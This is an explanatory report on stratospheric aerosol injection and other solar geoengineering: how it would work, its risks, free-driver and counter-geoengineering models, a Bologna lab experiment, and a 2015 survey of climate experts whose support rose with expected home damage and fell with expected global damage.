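# How Expected Local and Global Harms Shape Support for Risky Interventions against Global Catastrophic Risks

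## Risky interventions and the question of who is harmed

Geoengineering is the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the Earth's climate to counter global warming. In *Climate experts’ views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change* (2019), Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger surveyed 723 climate negotiators and scientists. They reported that experts who expect severe damage in their own country tend to favour geoengineering more, while those who expect severe damage worldwide tend to favour it less. The second result is surprising because severe global damage would seem to be the best reason to intervene in the global climate.

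A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide. Climate change is one under the more pessimistic projections. The Royal Society's policy briefing *Solar radiation modification* (2025) cites a UN estimate that warming would peak at about 3.1 °C this century under current policies. Erbach's briefing for the European Parliament, *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (2026), gives 2.4 °C if governments fully carry out their latest national plans. It also cites warnings from risk managers of mass displacement, financial breakdown and conflict. The main response is mitigation, or cutting greenhouse gas emissions, but it is behind schedule, so interest in other responses has grown.

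A risky intervention is a measure that could reduce a catastrophic risk but carries large dangers of its own. Solar geoengineering is the best-studied example. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a 2025 primer for European policymakers that described geoengineering as itself a source of global catastrophic risk. It warned that a sudden stop could make temperatures jump, that failures could cascade across ecosystems and societies, and that governments could rely on the technology and put off emission cuts, causing irreversible damage. The danger from a sudden stop has the firmest physical basis. The other dangers depend on social and ecological reactions that are much harder to predict.

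Many analysts assess a risky intervention by comparing the risks of a future with it to those of a future without it. The Royal Society regards this as one possible framing but warns that the comparison often involves value judgements, and that after deployment nobody could be sure how much worse things would have been otherwise. The Carnegie Endowment objects that the comparison often makes technology look like the only possible answer and so opens the way to further emissions.

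### How stratospheric aerosol injection works

There are two kinds of geoengineering. Carbon dioxide removal takes CO2 out of the air, which addresses the cause of warming. Solar radiation modification (SRM), also called solar geoengineering, cools the Earth by reflecting more sunlight, without removing greenhouse gases. Its most discussed form is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), which puts reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that begins at an altitude of about 8 km at high latitudes and about 20 km in the tropics.

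In the version that modellers study most, aircraft would release sulfur dioxide at that height. Over about a month the gas turns into sulfuric acid, which condenses into tiny sulfate droplets. Winds spread the droplets around the hemisphere within a few months, but few cross into the other hemisphere unless aircraft release the gas near the equator. The droplets scatter some sunlight back into space, so the surface absorbs less energy and cools. The Royal Society expects surface temperature to change within a couple of years of the start. No other known method could begin to lower temperatures so soon. Carbon dioxide leaves the air slowly, and a fifth of any amount emitted is still there after a thousand years.

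The real-world evidence on SAI comes from volcanoes. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere (published estimates range from 10 to 18 million), and by mid-1992 the planet had cooled by 0.3 to 0.5 °C. In climate models, 1 °C of cooling requires 8 to 16 million tonnes every year, so SAI on that scale would be roughly equivalent to one Pinatubo a year. Eruptions are an imperfect guide, though, because their effect fades before the oceans can respond in full. Under steady injection, the droplets would also grow larger, so they would scatter light less efficiently and fall out sooner.

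Because the particles stay aloft for only one or two years, aircraft would have to keep replacing them for a period that depends on emissions. If countries cut emissions sharply and later remove carbon dioxide from the air, SRM might be needed only to reduce peak warming, but Erbach estimates that even this would take about a century. If emissions never reach net zero, the injections would have to continue indefinitely.

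Recent estimates put the cost at a few tens of billions of US dollars a year for each degree of cooling, including aircraft development, which is cheap by the standards of climate policy. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger note that this is a small fraction of US economic output and conclude that cost is unlikely to hold deployment back. Existing large planes reach the stratosphere only at high latitudes, so special aircraft would be needed, and these would take around a decade to develop.

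A few countries, perhaps one, could therefore cool the planet without the others' agreement. Resources for the Future, an American research institute that ran a workshop on SRM with Harvard University in 2025, reports that a relatively small number of countries could deploy SAI unilaterally in the near future. New modelling presented at the workshop suggested that a small group of countries could do so effectively if they were far enough apart geographically. However, low cost does not put the technology within everyone's reach. In *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), an article from Harvard's Salata Institute, a researcher concludes that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the world's temperature. Both positions can be correct if only a few powerful states are capable of deployment.

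### The dangers, and where they would fall

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would damage the ozone layer in two ways. Sulfate droplets provide surfaces on which ozone reacts with chemicals left over from old refrigerants and sprays. The droplets also warm the stratosphere, which changes its chemistry and winds. Modelling so far points to a delay in the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. The surface reactions should weaken as the old chemicals disappear, so they would do less damage the later SAI begins.

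Rainfall makes it hard to say who SRM would harm. SRM would reduce average global rainfall, and by more than emission cuts that produced the same cooling, but the regional pattern matters more. Most tropical rain falls in a belt near the equator that shifts toward the warmer hemisphere. If a country injected particles only in the northern hemisphere, the belt would move south and the north would dry out. Volcanic eruptions in the northern hemisphere have been a leading cause of droughts in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. Roughly equal injections in both hemispheres, away from the equator, would avoid most of the shift. But SAI would probably still weaken the monsoons, and about 60% of the world's population lives in the monsoon lands of the northern hemisphere. Climate models differ in the size of the effect and even in which places would lose rain.

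Europe is a smaller example of this. SAI would warm the stratosphere over the tropics, which would tend to strengthen the winter storm track across the North Atlantic, bringing more rain to northern Europe and less to the south.

Stopping SRM suddenly would be worse, at least for a time, than never having started it. At least half of the warming it had masked would return within ten years, and nearly all of it within one or two decades. The Royal Society calculates that if SRM were masking as little as 0.4 °C, the planet would warm faster over a decade after the stop than it has in recent decades. Many species and ecosystems could not adapt at that speed. A pause of a few months to a year would do little harm, so the danger is a lasting interruption, which a war or political collapse might cause.

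Nor would SRM do anything directly about ocean acidification, which carbon dioxide causes as it dissolves in seawater.

The scale of these harms depends largely on who runs the programme. The Royal Society finds that SRM could ease many of the effects of climate change, though not all, but only with injection in both hemispheres, wide international agreement and a commitment that might last for centuries. A single state acting in its own interest could cause large climatic changes in countries that had no say. It would also be hard to prove whether SAI had caused a particular harm. In one set of simulations of Beijing's climate, with the same emissions and SAI programme each time, the first ten years looked like renewed warming in some runs and recovery in others, solely because of natural variation. If a country's harvests failed under SAI, its government could blame the programme, and nobody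 could show for years whether the programme was responsible.

Expert bodies differ in tone on SRM. The Royal Society accepts that policymakers might one day judge SRM less risky than going without it, but would accept it at most as a supplement to emission cuts. The UN Environment Programme was more dismissive in September 2026. *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the programme judged that current evidence does not support SRM as a viable response to climate change, partly because there is no global governance framework.

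Governments or citizens might also cut emissions less because SRM seems available, a political danger called mitigation deterrence or, often, moral hazard. Erbach cites a behavioural experiment with almost 2,300 participants in which information about SRM changed neither their behaviour nor the climate policies they preferred. This is somewhat reassuring about the public, but it is weak evidence about governments, which set emission targets.

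### Research, negotiation and deployment

Support for SRM can mean support for researching it, including it in climate negotiations, or using it. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger asked their respondents about each separately. They asked to what degree investment in research and development on geoengineering technologies such as solar radiation management should increase, how important it was to include geoengineering in the current international climate negotiations, and whether respondents would favour its large-scale use if a "climate emergency" were approaching. For each question, the two most favourable of four answers counted as support, so a respondent who favoured emergency use only "moderately" was classed as a supporter.

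Answers about research, negotiation and deployment were loosely correlated. The correlation was 0.60 between research and negotiation, 0.57 between research and deployment, and only 0.42 between negotiation and deployment, where 1 means perfect agreement. The last correlation may be the weakest because one delegate could want SRM on the agenda in order to ban it, while another could accept it as a last resort but see no reason to discuss it now.

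"Research" can cover very different activities. The *SAI Research Roadmap* from Reflective, a non-profit that develops data and tools on SRM, begins with two to three years of work on existing evidence, costing $30 million to $75 million. Small outdoor experiments follow, and then a test of how particles spread around the globe, which would take 4 to 11 years and cost between $270 million and $1.14 billion. In the last phase, "monitored cooling", the planet has begun to cool and scientists check the effects against their predictions. At some point in this sequence, research becomes deployment. Opponents of outdoor experiments fear this because the experiments need aircraft and particles that a state or company could then use on a larger scale. Supporters answer that a reckless emergency deployment becomes more likely if nobody has done the groundwork.

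The views of elites matter because a small number of them could decide whether to deploy a risky intervention. Elites here are people with influence on a decision, such as negotiators, officials, scientists and company leaders. They allocate research money and write agendas, and in a state capable of deployment they could order it without a popular vote.

The public has a different kind of power, which it has so far used mostly to stop experiments. Organisers cancelled outdoor experiments in Sweden and California after public opposition. Harvard's SCoPEx project, designed to study how particles behave in the stratosphere, ended in March 2024 after years of argument over ethics and governance. Resources for the Future says that public perceptions can also give SRM legitimacy and influence how governments regulate it, although few people in rich or poor countries yet know about specific methods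 such as SAI. Opinion polls on the subject therefore often record people's first reactions.

### Where SRM stands in late 2026

Nobody has deployed SRM at a scale that could cool the planet. Research is growing from a small base, and Erbach estimates that it receives less than 0.1% of all spending on climate research. Britain has the largest known public commitment. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £56.8 million on a programme that allows small, controlled outdoor experiments, and its Natural Environment Research Council is spending about £10 million on modelling. The Degrees Initiative, which supports scientists in developing countries, has given a little over $3 million to 39 projects in 23 such countries, a modest sum given the rainfall risks those countries face. Zarakas, Chay and colleagues (2026), in *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol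 injection*, note a marked recent rise in activity and have published open data so that researchers anywhere can study the local effects of SAI.

Private firms are also pursuing solar geoengineering. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, raised $60 million in October 2025, bringing its total to $75 million. It is developing its own particles and the equipment to release and monitor them. Make Sunsets, an American company, sells "cooling credits" for launching balloons that carry sulfur dioxide, in amounts too small to affect the climate. Mexico announced a ban on solar geoengineering experiments in January 2023 after the company launched balloons there without permission. By May 2026, four US states had banned such experiments and 14 more were considering it. The experiments have opponents in both main parties.

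No treaty deals specifically with SRM. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted what amounts to a moratorium on geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, with an exception for small-scale research in controlled settings. They reaffirmed it in November 2024. Another convention prohibits environmental modification for military or hostile purposes, but it would not cover a state that used SRM only to cool its climate. In April 2026 the EU's member governments called for a moratorium on deployment.

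According to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), states and companies are increasingly pursuing these technologies for strategic advantage, while regulation lags behind. The European Union has begun to prepare for a possible intervention without agreement. In October 2026 it opened a €35 million tender for research on how governments could detect an intervention, trace it to its source and assess its effects.

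## What a weighing of costs and benefits predicts

Suppose a person judges SRM only by its expected consequences, and supports it if it would prevent more harm than it would cause. A simple model puts this comparison into symbols. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The person supports SRM if

(1 − m) · e · (wL·DL + wG·DG) > wL·SL + wG·SG

The left side is the benefit of SRM. DL and DG are the damage that the person expects from climate change at home and worldwide, and the weights wL and wG, which add up to 1, measure how much the person cares about home and about the world. Confidence in mitigation is m, the chance that emission cuts prevent the damage, so 1 − m is the chance that the damage remains. SRM then removes a share e of that damage. The right side is the cost of SRM, with SL and SG as the side effects that the person expects at home and worldwide.

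Three predictions follow if everything else stays the same. One more unit of home-country damage adds (1 − m)·e·wL to the benefit, so support should rise with DL. One more unit of global damage adds (1 − m)·e·wG, so support should also rise with DG. A higher m shrinks the whole left side, because a person who trusts emission cuts expects less damage for SRM to remove. Support should therefore fall as confidence in mitigation rises. The results of Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger's survey matched the prediction about home-country damage but contradicted the other two. Certain changes to the model can reverse those two predictions.

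Suppose two people agree about everything except the damage to their own countries. For both, wL = 0.7, wG = 0.3, m = 0.4, e = 0.5, DG = 6, SL = 2 and SG = 3.

| | Resident of country A | Resident of country B |
|---|---|---|
| Home-country damage (DL) | 10 | 4 |
| Benefit | 0.6 × 0.5 × (7.0 + 1.8) = 2.64 | 0.6 × 0.5 × (2.8 + 1.8) = 1.38 |
| Cost | 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.30 | 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.30 |
| Position on SRM | Supports | Opposes |

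A's resident would stop supporting the intervention if m rose above about 0.48, because the benefit would then fall below the cost. B's resident is harder to persuade, because even at m = 0, when mitigation is certain to fail, the benefit only just equals the cost.

Someone who cared equally about all of humanity would compare a benefit of 1.80 with a cost of 3.00 and oppose SRM, whichever of the two countries they lived in. With the weights in the example, an extra unit of damage at home adds 0.21 to the benefit, while an extra unit worldwide adds only 0.09. A preference for one's own country can therefore explain why global damage raises support only slightly, but it cannot explain why global damage would lower support.

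### From persons to states: the free driver

A state that pursues only its own interest is like a person with wL = 1. Country A's government would compare a benefit of 3.0 with a cost of 2.0 and want to deploy, while B's would compare 1.2 with 2.0 and object. Because SRM is cheap and cools the whole planet, A could deploy it despite B's objection.

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, called such a country a free driver, by analogy with the free rider, who lets others pay for a shared benefit. Free riding leads to too little mitigation because each country pays for its own emission cuts but shares the benefit with everyone. The danger with SRM is too much cooling. If SRM costs almost nothing and other countries cannot undo it, the country that wants the most cooling, among those able to deploy it, will add particles until it is satisfied,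 and the others have to live with the result.

Countries have reason to want different amounts of cooling. *A Risk-Based Framework for Assessing the Effectiveness of Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* notes that some regions might fare worse with SAI than under unchecked warming. Baseline climate also affects how much cooling a country would want. By one estimate, economies grow fastest at an average temperature of about 13 °C. After 3 °C of warming, a country that averaged 16 °C before industrialisation would want 6 °C of cooling, while one that averaged 10 °C would already be at 13 °C and want none.

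Suppose three equally populous countries want 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 °C of cooling, and each country's loss is the square of the difference between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets. The free driver, which wants the most cooling, chooses 1.5 °C. It loses nothing and the others lose 0.25 and 1.00, for a total of 1.25. Cooling of 1.0 °C would give the lowest possible total, 0.50, and no cooling would give 3.50. In this example, the free driver's choice is much worse for the world than the best option but still better than no SRM.

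Weitzman's own loss function is less favourable to the free driver. He assumed that losses grow in proportion to the distance from a country's preferred cooling, and that too much cooling is worse than too little. For illustration, he set the penalties at 3/4 per unit of excess and 1/4 per unit of shortfall, a ratio he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. Applied to the same three countries, these penalties give a total loss of 1.125 under the free driver, 0.75 with no cooling and 0.375 at 0.5 °C, so the free driver is now worse than doing nothing. Whether unilateral SRM would harm the world as a whole therefore depends partly on how much worse people consider too much cooling than too little.

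Weitzman proposed to restrain the free driver by vote. In a world assembly with votes in proportion to population, three quarters would have to approve any increase in cooling, but one quarter could force a reduction. A small increase adds 3/4 of a unit of loss for everyone who already has enough cooling and removes 1/4 of a unit for everyone who wants more. Once more than a quarter of the population has enough, the losses therefore outweigh the gains, and a further increase can no longer win three quarters of the vote. In the example, all three countries would vote for 0.5 °C but only two for 1.0 °C, so the assembly would stop at 0.5 °C, where the total loss is lowest. The proof assumes that everyone weighs excess and shortage in the same ratio. The assembly would also need the power to bind states, and Weitzman himself called the proposal naive.

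A free driver might get the cooling it wants without acting. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) models climate risk and asset prices. In the model, the most vulnerable region able to deploy does so once warming reaches a level it will not tolerate, at a carbon dioxide concentration of about 512 parts per million. Other countries, expecting this, may organise a joint programme first, but they could not choose less cooling than the vulnerable region wants, because it would add the rest itself.

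Where the harm falls also depends on which country is the free driver. *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, by Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues, reports that unilateral deployment raised climate risk in the team's earlier modelling, especially in equatorial and tropical regions. Their newer model covers 155 countries and assumes that only the United States, China, India and Brazil could develop and deploy SAI independently. They tested coalitions of up to four large countries, each including at least one of those powers. When coalitions could choose the latitude of injection, the ones centred between the equator and 15° north did best, keeping economic losses no higher than in a world with 1.5 °C of warming. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that a few well-placed countries could do nearly as well as a worldwide agreement.

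### Counter-geoengineering

Weitzman assumed that other countries could not easily undo the free driver's cooling. *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) dropped that assumption. Counter-geoengineering means using technology to cancel the effect of SRM. A country might neutralise the particles, for instance by spraying a base that reacts with the sulfates, or release a greenhouse gas to warm the planet again. Neither technology exists yet, but the prospect of one could deter a free driver.

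In their basic model, a hotter country and a cooler country choose at the same time how much to cool or warm the planet. Each loses (b/2) times the squared difference between the resulting temperature and the one it prefers, plus (c/2) times the square of its own effort. Unlike Weitzman's free driver, these countries bear a cost for intervening, and each extra degree of cooling or warming costs more than the last.

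With b = 2 and c = 1, suppose the hotter country wants 3 °C of cooling and the cooler one wants 1 °C. If cooling is the only option, the hotter country provides 2.0 °C alone, less than it wants because of the rising cost. If warming is also possible, the cooler country uses it to offset some of the cooling, and the hotter one responds with more cooling. They settle at 2.8 °C of cooling and 1.2 °C of warming, for a net cooling of 1.6 °C. Their combined loss, including what they spend, rises from 4.0 to about 7.0. Heyen and colleagues call this a climate clash and prove that it always leaves the two countries worse off in total than the free-driver outcome.

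The threat of a clash can still lead to agreement. The model allows for a treaty on joint deployment or a moratorium on both deliberate cooling and deliberate warming. A free driver who faces no countermeasures never accepts a moratorium, and it accepts joint deployment only if the countries' preferences are fairly close. If the other side can take countermeasures, the free driver always prefers joint deployment to a clash, and it will even accept a moratorium when preferences are far apart. But if global warming is doing serious damage, a moratorium can leave the world worse off than the free driver would.

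Heyen and colleagues also set the model's parameters using estimates of economic damage and deployment costs. With these estimates, free driving begins when the two countries' preferred temperatures differ by only about 0.8 °C. Counter-geoengineering then leads to a clash within a fairly narrow range of disagreement, and usually to a moratorium when disagreement is large. A clash would be more likely if SRM cost much more relative to its benefits. A version with seven countries gave similar results. The model leaves out payments between countries because they often meet political opposition, though they could make more agreements possible.

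### A laboratory test

*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) tested free driving with 144 undergraduates at the University of Bologna, who played in teams of two for real money. The instructions called cooling "production" and never mentioned climate change.

Each team received 150 points per round and an ideal group total of 2, 6 or 10 units of production. It lost 4 points for every unit it produced and 10 for every unit by which the group's total missed its ideal. A team with an ideal of 10 therefore gained by producing until the total reached 10, whatever the others wanted. The teams first played ten rounds in pairs, then fifteen in groups of six, with two teams for each ideal. Half of the groups could only add units, while the other half could also remove them after the first five rounds. Removing units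 represented counter-geoengineering.

A group of six would have earned the most jointly with a total of 6. Theory predicted that the teams with an ideal of 10 would push the total to 10, and the groups without counter-geoengineering averaged 9.8. Joint earnings were 82% of the maximum, compared with a predicted 87%. The teams with an ideal of 10 did 86% of the production and still earned about 65% more than those with an ideal of 2.

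Counter-geoengineering brought the average total down to 5.97, almost exactly the best value of 6, but joint earnings fell to 34% of the maximum. The total varied widely. Groups hit 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, while the total was zero or less in about 23% and at least 15 in about 16%. Theory had predicted a costly struggle in which some teams produced as much as they could and others removed as much as they could, leaving joint earnings at 67% of the maximum. The actual struggle was milder and cost 22% of the maximum, but missing the target cost another 44%.

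Abatayo and colleagues suggest that many teams held back to avoid escalation, which made it hard for the others to guess how much to add or remove. The swings became smaller with practice but never disappeared. Every type of team earned less than it did in the groups that could only add. The potential free drivers lost the most, earning an average of 23 points per round instead of 115.

It is uncertain how far this applies to governments, because the teams could not negotiate with each other and the game had no side effects, sanctions or military threats. *The strategic and governance implications of solar radiation modification* (Cherry et al., 2024) reviews the experimental research, including a later experiment, and suggests that free driving can produce too much cooling, though less than theory predicts, and that counter-geoengineering leads to costly conflict with little effect on the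 final amount of cooling. In the Bologna experiment, by contrast, groups came very close to the predicted total, and counter-geoengineering cut it by about 40%. The finding that countermeasures are expensive therefore seems more reliable than any estimate of how much cooling would result.

In *The human factor limits hope of climate fixes*, an article from EIEE, the European research institute where some of the experimenters work, one experimenter compares such games to the wind tunnels engineers use to find flaws in a new aeroplane. The comparison is fair for this game, which tested how conflicting wishes turn into an outcome. Because the experimenters assigned each team its ideal amount of cooling, they could not test whether people who expect more damage want more cooling.

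### What the model leaves out

The personal model treats a small chance of disaster as equivalent to a certain but minor harm with the same average. Many people are risk-averse and would consider the small chance of disaster worse. Suppose A's resident squares each harm, which gives large harms much more weight. Without SRM, a 60% chance of a harm of 8.8 gives an average score of about 46. If SRM halves that harm and has certain side effects of 2.3, the score drops to about 29, and the resident supports SRM more strongly than someone who isn't risk-averse would. If the side effects instead have a 95% chance of being 1 and a 5% chance of being 27, they still average 2.3, but the score rises to about 61 and the resident opposes SRM. Risk aversion can therefore raise or lower support for SRM, depending on whether the person expects the worst harms to come from climate change or from SRM.

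Even this calculation requires known probabilities, and nobody has reliable ones for SRM, a situation economists call deep uncertainty. Dykema, Keith and colleagues (2014), in *Stratospheric controlled perturbation experiment*, warned that "unknown unknowns" in the stratosphere could significantly change the assessment of the risks. Meier and Traeger (2026) note that computer models combining the economy and the climate tend to show large benefits from SRM when they leave out uncertainty, but that the results depend heavily on the assumed side effects (S in the personal model) and on how well SRM cools the planet (e). A's resident would switch to opposing SRM if e were 0.43 instead of 0.5, or if the side effects were 15% worse, and current knowledge cannot rule out errors of that size.

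The model captures only part of distrust. A higher S or a lower e can represent a person's expectation that governments will run SRM badly. But *Towards legitimacy of the solar geoengineering research enterprise* describes opponents who consider the technology ungovernable, and others who fear that research will build momentum towards deployment whatever it reveals about the risks. For them, the decision depends on who would control the programme and whether anyone could stop it, and an estimate of average side effects does not capture these concerns.

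The model does not capture every moral objection. Some opponents regard SRM as inherently undesirable, and *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* examines the charge that SRM amounts to playing God, in terms of knowledge, control and benevolence. Doubts about knowledge and control could enter the calculation as a higher S, but someone who thinks humans have no right to manage the planet's sunlight would oppose SRM however large DL and DG became.

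## The 2015 survey of climate negotiators and scientists

The survey's questions on geoengineering go back to a workshop at Columbia University, where the economist Astrid Dannenberg heard the ethicist Clive Hamilton and the physicist David Keith argue for nearly opposite positions. In *The future of geoengineering*, a post about the study, she writes that she and her doctoral student Sonja Zitzelsberger wanted to question people who knew more about geoengineering than the public and would have more influence over it. They expected experts who had lost faith in emission cuts and feared severe climate damage to be more open to geoengineering. A simple cost-benefit analysis leads to the same predictions.

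### Who took part

The survey had 723 respondents from 153 countries, according to *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?*, a news item from the international research network Future Earth. Of these, 213 were recruited through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, and 510 through the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which governments negotiate.

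Dannenberg, Zitzelsberger and Tavoni (2017), in *Climate negotiators' and scientists' assessments of the climate negotiations*, describe how they recruited participants for what appears to be the same survey. They emailed an online questionnaire in the months before the December 2015 Paris climate conference. For the IPCC group, they contacted authors and reviewers of the panel's fifth assessment report. For the UNFCCC group, they used the attendance lists of four annual conferences between 2010 and 2014 to contact every member of a national delegation whose address they could find. Delegations include scientists and representatives of interest groups as well as officials, so "negotiators" is a loose label. In the geoengineering study, 58% of the UNFCCC group worked for a national government body, compared with 11% of the IPCC group.

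The IPCC group came from richer countries, where income per head averaged about $35,700, compared with about $17,500 for the UNFCCC group. The scientists were also older, more often male and more often trained in the natural sciences.

Dannenberg and colleagues emailed about 10,000 people, and 656 completed the questionnaire. The completion rate was 5% for the UNFCCC list and 22% for the IPCC list. The geoengineering study has 67 more respondents, probably because it kept people who had left some questions blank. The UNFCCC respondents were spread across continents in much the same proportions as the people who did not complete the survey. People who started the questionnaire and gave up had answered 20 of 21 early questions much like those who finished. Neither comparison shows what the people who ignored the email thought about geoengineering. But the questionnaire's introduction described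 it as a survey on international climate policy in general, so strong feelings about geoengineering probably had little influence on who took part.

### What counted as support

Each of the three questions on geoengineering also allowed the answer "I don't know". Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger left these answers out of their summary of support and divided the rest as follows.

| | Counted as support | Counted as non-support | Respondents with an opinion | Support among them | Support among all 723 |
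|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Including geoengineering in negotiations | Very important; important | Moderately important; not important | 686 | 45% | about 43% |
| Investing more in research | High degree; moderate degree | Low degree; no degree | 662 | 53% | about 49% |
| Deploying it in a climate emergency | Very much; moderately | Indifferent; not at all | 579 | 64% | about 51% |

Published figures for this survey differ because some are shares of respondents with an opinion and others, like those in the last column, are shares of the whole sample. The difference is largest for deployment, on which one respondent in five gave no usable opinion, compared with 8% on research and 5% on inclusion. Deployment has the support of 64% of those with an opinion but only about half of the whole sample. Cherry and colleagues cite figures close to those in the last column, with 42% support for inclusion,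 half for research and 52% for deployment. Rounding, or a different treatment of people who skipped a question, could account for the remaining gaps. The lower figure is safer for estimating how many experts favour emergency deployment, because someone who answers "I don't know" has not endorsed it.

The cut-off between support and non-support differs between questions, so the results don't show that experts prefer using geoengineering to discussing it. A respondent who chose the "moderate" option every time would count as a supporter of research and deployment but not of inclusion.

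The deployment question also asked respondents to imagine that conventional mitigation could no longer avert a catastrophic event caused by climate change. In the simple model, this sets the chance that mitigation succeeds to zero and makes the expected damage very large for everyone, so respondents' real beliefs about damage and mitigation can affect their answers less. Many people who oppose SRM today could accept it under those conditions.

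Only the research question mentioned solar radiation management and its aim of lowering global temperature. The question on inclusion came earlier and listed only "geo-engineering" among other topics for negotiation, so some respondents may also have had carbon dioxide removal in mind. The other topics were global emission targets, targets for individual economic sectors, technology transfer, land use and adaptation. Respondents rated these topics 3.35 on average, on a scale from 1 (not important) to 4 (very important), and the answers on geoengineering differed significantly from those on each of the other topics.

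Support was higher in the UNFCCC group than in the IPCC group on all three questions. Among respondents with an opinion, half of the UNFCCC group and 31% of the IPCC group wanted geoengineering included in the negotiations. The gap was widest on research, at 64% compared with 31%, and narrowest on emergency deployment, at 68% compared with 52%.

### Two measures of damage at home

Survey respondents rated the consequences of climate change for living conditions up to 2100, first for the world and then for their home country. They could answer "very negative", "negative", "neither negative nor positive", "positive" or "I don't know". They were told to assume no new international climate agreement, so their answers are fairly close to the model's DL and DG, the damage expected if mitigation fails.

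Counting only "very negative" answers as severe damage, 49% of respondents expected severe damage worldwide and 30% expected it in their own country. The average answers imply that at least nine in ten expected negative or very negative consequences for the world, and at least eight in ten expected them for their own country. The survey therefore mostly compares people who expect very bad consequences with people who expect bad ones. It provides little evidence about experts who expect minor harm or none, because hardly any took part.

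The other measure of home damage comes from economic projections rather than the respondent's opinion. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger used estimates by the economists Burke, Hsiang and Miguel of how unchecked warming would change each country's output per head by 2100, compared with a world without climate change. The projections assume very high emissions and fast economic growth. They range from a loss of 96% to a gain of more than 1,400%, with some cold countries among those that gain. With gains counted as zero, the average projected loss was 55% in the UNFCCC group and 34% in the IPCC group. The projections are too extreme to treat as forecasts, but they rank countries by how much they stand to lose.

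Respondents from countries with worse projections expected worse consequences at home, as they should if both measures capture the same thing. This result comes from an analysis of 477 respondents that held their expectations for the world fixed. People from richer countries were also more optimistic about consequences at home. The link between projections and expectations weakened as income rose, and the estimates imply that it disappears at about $60,000 per head. One possible reason is that people in very rich countries trust their societies to adapt.

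For confidence in mitigation there were again two measures. Before the Paris conference, governments were submitting pledges known as intended nationally determined contributions. Four questions asked how confident respondents were that

- the pledges would together keep warming below 2 °C,
- monitoring would lead most countries to strengthen pledges that fell short,
- the strengthened pledges would then be enough, and
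- most countries would do what they had promised.

Respondents answered on a scale from 1 ("not confident at all") to 4 ("very confident"), and each person's score was the average of their four answers. The mean score was 1.85, a little below "moderately confident".

This average combines confidence that countries will keep their pledges with confidence that the pledges are sufficient, and the two can move in opposite directions. Dannenberg and colleagues found that each additional conference attended as a delegate made a person about 2 percentage points more likely to be confident that countries would keep their pledges, and about 2 points less likely to be confident that the pledges would meet the 2 °C goal. The geoengineering study did not control for attendance.

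For the other measure, respondents estimated how far the United States, China, the European Union and two groups of developing countries would cut emissions by 2050 without any new agreement. They were more hopeful here, averaging 2.66 on a four-point scale.

### The probit model

A probit model is a standard method for outcomes with only two values, such as support and non-support. In simplified form, the model in the study was

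P(support) = Φ(a + b·H + c·G + d·M + controls)

H is 1 if the respondent expects severe damage in their home country and 0 otherwise, and G is defined the same way for the world. M is confidence in national pledges. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. The controls were confidence in emission cuts without an agreement, the country's carbon dioxide emissions per head, and the respondent's group, sex, age, training and type of employer. The model for inclusion in negotiations also controlled for how important the respondent considered the other five topics.

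The coefficients b, c and d are hard to interpret directly because the curve is steeper in the middle than at the ends. If b were 0.7, for example, expecting severe damage at home would raise the probability of support from 50% to 76% for one person, but from 7% to only 21% for another. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger therefore report average marginal effects. For home damage, they use the model to predict each respondent's probability of support with H = 1 and with H = 0, leaving everything else unchanged, and then average the differences across all respondents. For confidence in pledges, the effect is the average change in probability per scale point.

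The main estimates exclude respondents who lacked an answer on any of the variables, which leaves between 385 and 447 of the 723.

### Opposite effects of home and global damage

The table gives the effects in percentage points from the model that does not control for national income. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published estimates and test statistics.

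| | Inclusion in negotiations | More research | Emergency deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects severe damage at home | +11 (1 to 21) | +25 (15 to 35) | +11 (1 to 21) |
| Expects severe damage worldwide | −16 (−25 to −7) | −19 (−28 to −10) | −9 (−19 to 1) |
| Confidence in pledges, per scale point | +8 (0 to 16) | +16 (8 to 24) | +7 (−2 to 16) |
| Respondents | 447 | 432 | 385 |

Respondents who expected severe damage at home were more supportive on all three questions, as the simple model predicts. The effect on research is large and precisely estimated, but the effects on inclusion and deployment could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

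Expecting severe global damage had the opposite effect to the one the model predicts. The evidence is strong for inclusion and research but weaker for deployment, where the interval includes zero and the effect is significant only at the lenient 10% level.

Respondents with more confidence in pledges were more supportive of SRM, which also contradicts the model's prediction that faith in mitigation makes experts less interested in it. A full scale point is a big difference on this measure because most respondents were near the bottom of the scale. For a more typical difference of one standard deviation (0.58 scale points), the effects are about 5 points on inclusion, 9 on research and 4 on deployment (not significant). The alternative measure, confidence in emission cuts without an agreement, had a significant effect only on deployment, where it was also positive, at 9 points.

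In *The future of geoengineering*, Dannenberg writes that these results surprised the two researchers. They had expected experts who were more pessimistic about mitigation and climate damage to be more supportive of geoengineering, but these experts were less supportive. Greater fear of damage was associated with greater openness to geoengineering only when the damage was to the expert's home country.

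The effects of expecting home damage and expecting global damage largely cancel out, so the most alarmed experts, who expected both, were about as supportive as the least alarmed, who expected neither. They would be about 5 percentage points less likely to support inclusion, 6 points more likely to support research and 2 points more likely to support deployment. These figures are approximate because they add the two effects together, and the probit curve is not a straight line. Each sum also combines two uncertain estimates, so probably none of the three differs reliably from zero.

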